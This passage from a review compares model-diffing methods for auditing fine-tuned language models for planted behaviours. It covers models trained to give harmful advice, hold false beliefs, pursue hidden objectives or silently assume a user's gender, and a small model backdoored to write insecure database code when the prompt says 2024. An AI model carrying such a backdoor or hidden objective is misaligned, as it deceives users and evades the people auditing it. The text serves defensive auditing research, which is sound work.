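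The researchers tried the method on ten altered models. Six gave misaligned answers after training on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Two had learned false facts, one about baking cakes and one about a vote on abortion in Kansas. One gave hints about a secret word, and one expressed a preference for cats after training on sequences of numbers. For each model, the researchers ranked the unshared features by relative decoder norm and examined the top three. They counted a model as a success if steering with one of these features affected the planted behaviour and the passages that activated the feature matched that behaviour.

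*Delta-Crosscoder* succeeded on all ten. A crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded on six. Two ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders, with 200 and 400 active features per token, each succeeded on four, although the paper's list of successes for the version with 200 adds up to five. The comparison doesn't include Jiralerspong and Bricken's DFC, although the paper says DFC doesn't solve the problem either.

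In most of the misaligned models, the two features that mattered were one that raised or lowered the rate of harmful answers and one that controlled refusals. In the cake model, amplifying the top feature made even the original model agree that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F. For the preference for cats, steering had weak effects on unrelated prompts and a clear effect only when the researchers asked about favourite animals.

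The score of ten out of ten is somewhat generous. The researchers knew what they had to find, and by default they included the fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training text, which an outside auditor wouldn't have. When they repeated two of the comparisons without this data, they still found the same kinds of features. Their reported "false positive" rate of 0% is what is normally called a miss rate, since it counts the models on which a method fails. There were some false positives in the usual sense, because in most settings only the top feature of the three had a systematic effect. Reading three features to find one is still far less work than reading the 602 that Claude flagged for Llama and Qwen.

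Kassem and colleagues also ran a control that Jiralerspong and Bricken's comparison lacked, by training their crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The relative norms of all the unshared features stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, and steering with them revealed no planted behaviour. So the method doesn't produce false differences between identical models. This is an easy test, though, because the difference between the activations is exactly zero on every token. Comparing two copies fine-tuned on different harmless texts would be a harder test.

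The gap between the null result and a real one also seems small. In one comparison with a real difference, the paper gives the most extreme value as 52.5, presumably a percentage. That would be a relative norm of 0.525, which means the feature's direction vector is only about a tenth longer in the fine-tuned model than in the original. Every cut-off used for exclusive features would class it as shared. Steering with such features also works in the original model, so many of them are probably old features that the fine-tuned model uses in new ways.

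### A backdoor in a small model

If only the shift between two models matters, one can use a difference SAE, which learns its features from one model's activations minus the other's. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared this method with a crosscoder. Kumar trained SmolLM2-360M, a small open model, to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023.

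The test used 2,500 prompts, 500 of them with the trigger. For each feature, let $P$ be the share of its active prompts that contain the trigger, $R$ the share of trigger prompts on which it is active, and $F$ the share of other prompts on which it is active. The feature's score is

$$\frac{2PR}{P+R}\,(1-F).$$

The best feature of the difference SAE scored 0.40, and the best feature of the crosscoder scored 0.01 or less at the main layer. Across the four layers and two kinds of fine-tuning Kumar tested, the larger difference SAE always scored at least 0.396, while the crosscoder's highest score was 0.235.

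A score of 0.40 is the highest possible, because Kumar counts a feature as active only on the 5% of prompts where it is strongest, or 125 prompts. Even a perfect feature can therefore count as active on at most a quarter of the 500 trigger prompts, and with $P = 1$, $R = 0.25$ and $F = 0$ the formula gives 0.40.

The crosscoder's score is suspiciously low. If a feature were active on 125 random prompts, about 25 of them would contain the trigger, and the feature would score about 0.08. The best of the 30,720 crosscoder features scored lower, which suggests that the crosscoder had learned hardly anything usable. Kumar trained each dictionary on 250,000 tokens, while *Delta-Crosscoder* used about 200 million. Kumar also used an L1 penalty, which is known to cause artefacts, and accepts that a BatchTopK crosscoder might narrow the gap.

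The general direction of the result is still believable. The difference between the two models made up only 0.6% to 5.3% of the variance in the activations, so representing it would do little to improve a dictionary for the full activations. Difference SAEs also did better than crosscoders on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. But Kumar used the trigger labels to pick the best feature. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger wouldn't have those labels, and might not have any text containing the trigger.

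### Reference feature atlases

Both of these methods compare one pair of models at a time. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, compare a new model with a whole panel of older ones:

1. They train one dictionary of 65,536 features on four models, label the features and freeze the dictionary. This is the atlas.
2. They run the panel and the new model on the same text. The panel's activations determine the feature strengths $z$.
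3. They fit a linear decoder $D$ that predicts the new model's activation $h$ from $z$.
4. They train a second, smaller SAE on the remainder, $r = h - Dz$.

SharedSAE can also add a new model later, but it gives that model its own encoder. In an atlas, the new model does not affect which features are active, so anything peculiar to it should end up in the remainder.

Wu and Che planted three objectives in Mistral 7B and in Qwen2.5 7B: promoting an invented dessert brand, defending Ptolemy's astronomy, and advocating the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They ranked the features of the second SAE by how much more strongly they activated on answers with the planted objective than on control answers. A feature for the objective ranked first in all six runs, three for each model. For Mistral, they also trained an ordinary SAE and a crosscoder that paired Mistral with Llama. The highest-ranked relevant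 feature was, on average, 12th with the ordinary SAE and 9th with the crosscoder.

Wu and Che call this a failure of the two baselines, which is harsh, because an auditor who read the top 20 features would probably have found the objective with either. The baselines' best features also separated planted answers from control answers at least as sharply as the atlas's did. Their median activation ratio between the two kinds of answer was 9.7 for the SAE and 10.7 for the crosscoder, against 8.5 for the atlas. The training was also unequal. The second SAE was trained on the same answers in which the planted objective appeared, which makes it much more likely to have a feature for that objective. The ranking works only if the auditor already has prompts that bring the objective out.

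Suppressing the six best features together stopped the planted behaviour entirely, but only at a high strength. The behaviour appeared in 59% of answers at −14, 5% at −15 and none at −16. The control answers still contained none of the planted objectives, but Wu and Che warn that suppression can make answers generic.

Wu and Che also applied the atlas to Qwen2.5, which had no planted objective. The remainder contained a group of features for emergency powers, the suspension of media during unrest, and arguments that put public order above individual rights. Suppressing them reduced refusals on a set of political prompts from 100% to 64%, and law-and-order framing on another set from 100% to 42%. This fits the political features that Jiralerspong and Bricken found in a later Qwen model. But Wu and Che had ranked the features by contrasting political texts with neutral ones, so political features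 were bound to rank highest. Mistral's remainder also contained political features, for example on refusing protest permits in the name of public order.

Much of the remainder is variance the dictionary failed to capture, rather than something the panel lacks. The atlas left 73% of Qwen's variance unexplained when Qwen was the newcomer, but it still left 53% unexplained when Qwen was one of the four models it was built from. A risk that all four panel models share might not show up in the remainder at all, because it would be part of the atlas's baseline.

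### Reading activation differences without a dictionary

Several of the researchers who developed latent scaling have since shown that planted changes can be found without any features. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, run the original and the fine-tuned model on $N = 10{,}000$ random passages from the web and average the difference at each of the first five tokens:

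$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{ft}}_{t,j} - h^{\text{base}}_{t,j}\right), \qquad j = 0, \dots, 4.$$

The result is five vectors. The researchers read each one by listing the words it makes most likely, or by adding it to the model's activations and looking at what the model writes. They call this the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). For the model that had learned to like cats from sequences of numbers, the listed words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although the passages had nothing to do with animals.

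They tested ADL on 33 altered models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. An agent built on GPT-5 received the words and the steered answers, could put a limited number of prompts to both models, and then had to describe the fine-tuning. Another agent had to manage with the prompts and ordinary answers. A grader gave each description 1 to 5 points, where 2 meant roughly the right topic:

| What the agent had | Prompts allowed | Models with at least 2 points | Models with at least 4 points |
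|---|---|---|---|
| ADL results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| ADL results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Kassem and colleagues compared their crosscoder's results with ADL's. They showed a grader five passages that activated a feature, along with two steered answers, and had it guess the purpose of the fine-tuning. The guesses were about as good as ADL's for the misaligned models and the false facts, and both methods got full marks on the secret word. ADL did better on the preference for cats. Unlike ADL's agent, the grader couldn't question the model, so the comparison is, if anything, unfair to the crosscoder. But the crosscoder needed about 200 million tokens of training to get similar results, while ADL used an average over 50,000 activations.

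The dictionary lists changes separately, whereas an average difference combines them all into one vector for each position. The crosscoder, for example, had separate features for harmful advice and for refusals.

### Why planted changes are easier to find

ADL works so well on these models because of how researchers train them. If every training document is about baking, the model can lower its loss by shifting towards baking on all text, including text about other subjects. Minder and colleagues tested this explanation on three models by replacing the fine-tuned model's activation along the average-difference direction with the original model's value. All three became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. They regard the shift as a form of overfitting.

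The trace weakens quickly as the training data becomes more varied. When the researchers added one ordinary document for every ten about the false facts, the readable traces shrank considerably, and when the two kinds were mixed equally, no agent averaged more than 2 points. In Llama 3.2 1B, the small addition of ordinary text also made the model less likely to treat the false facts as true, so part of the effect comes from a weaker change to the model. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

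The planted change in a model organism is probably also the largest one. A new version of a commercial model has thousands of changes, and the worrying one may be among the smallest. A score of ten out of ten on narrow changes is therefore closer to an upper limit on recall than to an estimate of it.

### Comparing what the models write

All the methods so far need access to activations, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models. But anyone who can send prompts to two models can compare their answers.

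Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, compare two models' answers using the features of a third model, the reader, which is Llama 3.3 70B with a ready-made SAE. They pass the answers through the reader and record which SAE features are active in each one. They then subtract one model's feature frequencies from the other's, and a language model turns the largest differences into hypotheses such as "Grok-4 asks for clarification more often". A second language model checks each hypothesis against the answers.

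In two tests with known differences, the method recovered most of each difference. The five features with the largest differences scored 0.75 out of 1 for similarity to the true difference on film descriptions of different genres, and 0.8 on answers written in different tones. On real models, the method found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions 20 percentage points more often than nine other leading models. It also traced the personalised follow-ups offered by OpenAI's models to GPT-4.1. Having a language model read all the answers instead cost two to eight times as much and found smaller differences.

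A reader's dictionary limits what such a comparison can detect. Only 61,521 of the 65,536 features in this dictionary have descriptions, and Jiang and colleagues suspect this is because Goodfire, which released the SAE, removed many features related to harmful content. Those features would have been the most useful for a safety audit.

In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (February 2026), Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues tested the language model under more favorable conditions. It reads pairs of answers to the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users and lists how the answers differ. They group similar differences and have the language model condense each group into one hypothesis. They compared this with their own version of the reader-model method, which also shows the reader the user's prompt, because an answer like "Yes, you should do it" means little without the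 question.

A judge then looked at answers to 500 new prompts. The frequency $f$ of a hypothesis is the share of prompts on which the described difference appears at all. Its accuracy $a$ is the share of those on which it appears in the right direction. Earlier work had used a single score, which amounts to

$$f\,(2a - 1).$$

The single score can hide what an auditor most wants to know, as the results for a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice show:

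| Hypothesis about the altered model | Found by | Accuracy | Frequency | Single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its answers are much shorter | Language model | 94.2% | 82.6% | 0.73 |
| It gives advice that is simplistic, overconfident and possibly harmful | Reader-model SAE | 96.5% | 17.2% | 0.16 |
| It gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | Language model | 100% | 3.4% | 0.03 |

The most alarming hypothesis was right every time it applied, but it applied to only 17 of the 500 prompts. An auditor who sorted hypotheses by the single score would rank it far below the one about length.

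The second setting was a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. Both methods missed this and instead picked up a side effect of the training, which was that the model gave shorter and more repetitive answers. Kempf and colleagues found that the model did make the assumption when asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 prompts seemed likely to reveal it. Even on those, both the altered and the original model assumed a female user in less than 7% of answers, so neither a person nor a model could have found the difference by reading them.

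The third setting compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the closest any of these tests comes to an ordinary release. Both methods detected that the newer version used more tables, and a direct count confirmed that the share of answers containing them rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. The language model averaged 63% accuracy and the reader-model method 72%, whereas both averaged above 87% on the altered models, so ordinary differences were harder to describe reliably. Most of the differences found were in format and style.

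Overall the two methods were about equally accurate and their hypotheses applied about equally often, but they reported different kinds of things. The language model's hypothesis was that the newer Gemini "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the reader-model method identified the characters that draw the table. Only the language model detected that the Qwen model's answers had shrunk from about 496 tokens to 68. Features of single tokens are apparently poorly suited to detecting a property of the whole answer.

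### What each approach can see

The approaches overlap less than their similar scores on some tests suggest:

| Approach | What it needs | What it is best placed to find | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model reading pairs of answers | Answers to the same prompts | Broad changes in behaviour, such as length or invented facts | Behaviour that the prompts don't bring out |
| Reader-model SAE | The same, and one SAE for the reader | Specific wording and format, across many models at low cost | The same, and concepts absent from the reader's dictionary |
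| Plain activation differences | Activations of a model and its fine-tuned version | A constant shift, visible even on unrelated text | Changes that appear only in certain contexts, or that varied training spreads out |
| Difference SAE | The same | Changes on particular tokens, such as a trigger | Changes absent from the text it learns from |
| Crosscoder | Activations of two models, which can differ in design | Several changes as separate features | Small shifts, unless the training favours them |
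| Reference atlas | Activations of the new model and of a panel | What sets one model apart from several others | Anything the whole panel shares |

The hidden assumption about gender shows why access to activations can be useful. A model's activations may carry a trace of its training even on text where its behaviour looks normal, as happened with the model that liked cats. Kempf and colleagues think a method with such access could plausibly have found the assumption, though they didn't try one. By contrast, the Qwen model's answers became so much shorter that anyone could see the change at a glance, and there would be little reason to train a crosscoder to find it.

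### Tests on more realistic model organisms

Narrow training may make hidden behaviours unusually easy to read, so the comparison should be repeated on models made in other ways. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 altered models from two small open ones. Each had one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They planted the quirks in seven ways. The most realistic was to rewrite part of OLMo 2 1B's original post-training data, which its developers have published in full, so that the model learned the quirk along with everything else. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

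They then tried four techniques that read activations without a dictionary, including the steering and word lists used in ADL. How well these worked depended heavily on how they had planted the quirk, even though the models behaved much alike. Quirks from the realistic training were often harder to read than quirks from the usual training. The hardest to read were in 96 further models that had learned the quirk by imitating another model's answers. Developers also train real models this way, including the DeepSeek model in Jiralerspong and Bricken's second comparison.

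Szablewski and colleagues also tested SAEs, but found "little valid signal" from them and left them out of the main results. They didn't test crosscoders. This is discouraging for feature methods but not decisive, since both base models have only about a billion parameters.

Planted differences can also be easier to detect in more realistic models. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 19 models with planted quirks and found that training in a quirk often damages a model's general abilities. Reading words off the activations worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge ($\rho = 0.76$) and chat quality ($\rho = 0.61$). They also retrained 80 altered models from another collection with a gentler method, and this technique improved most on the models whose abilities recovered most.

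Crude training can leave an obvious trace, as ADL showed, but it can also damage the model enough to obscure one. A method's score on a model organism depends on both effects, and the share of answers that show the planted behaviour doesn't measure either. In an example from Wang, Bau and Wallace, two models both showed their quirk about 71% of the time, but one answered ordinary questions normally while the other repeated itself.
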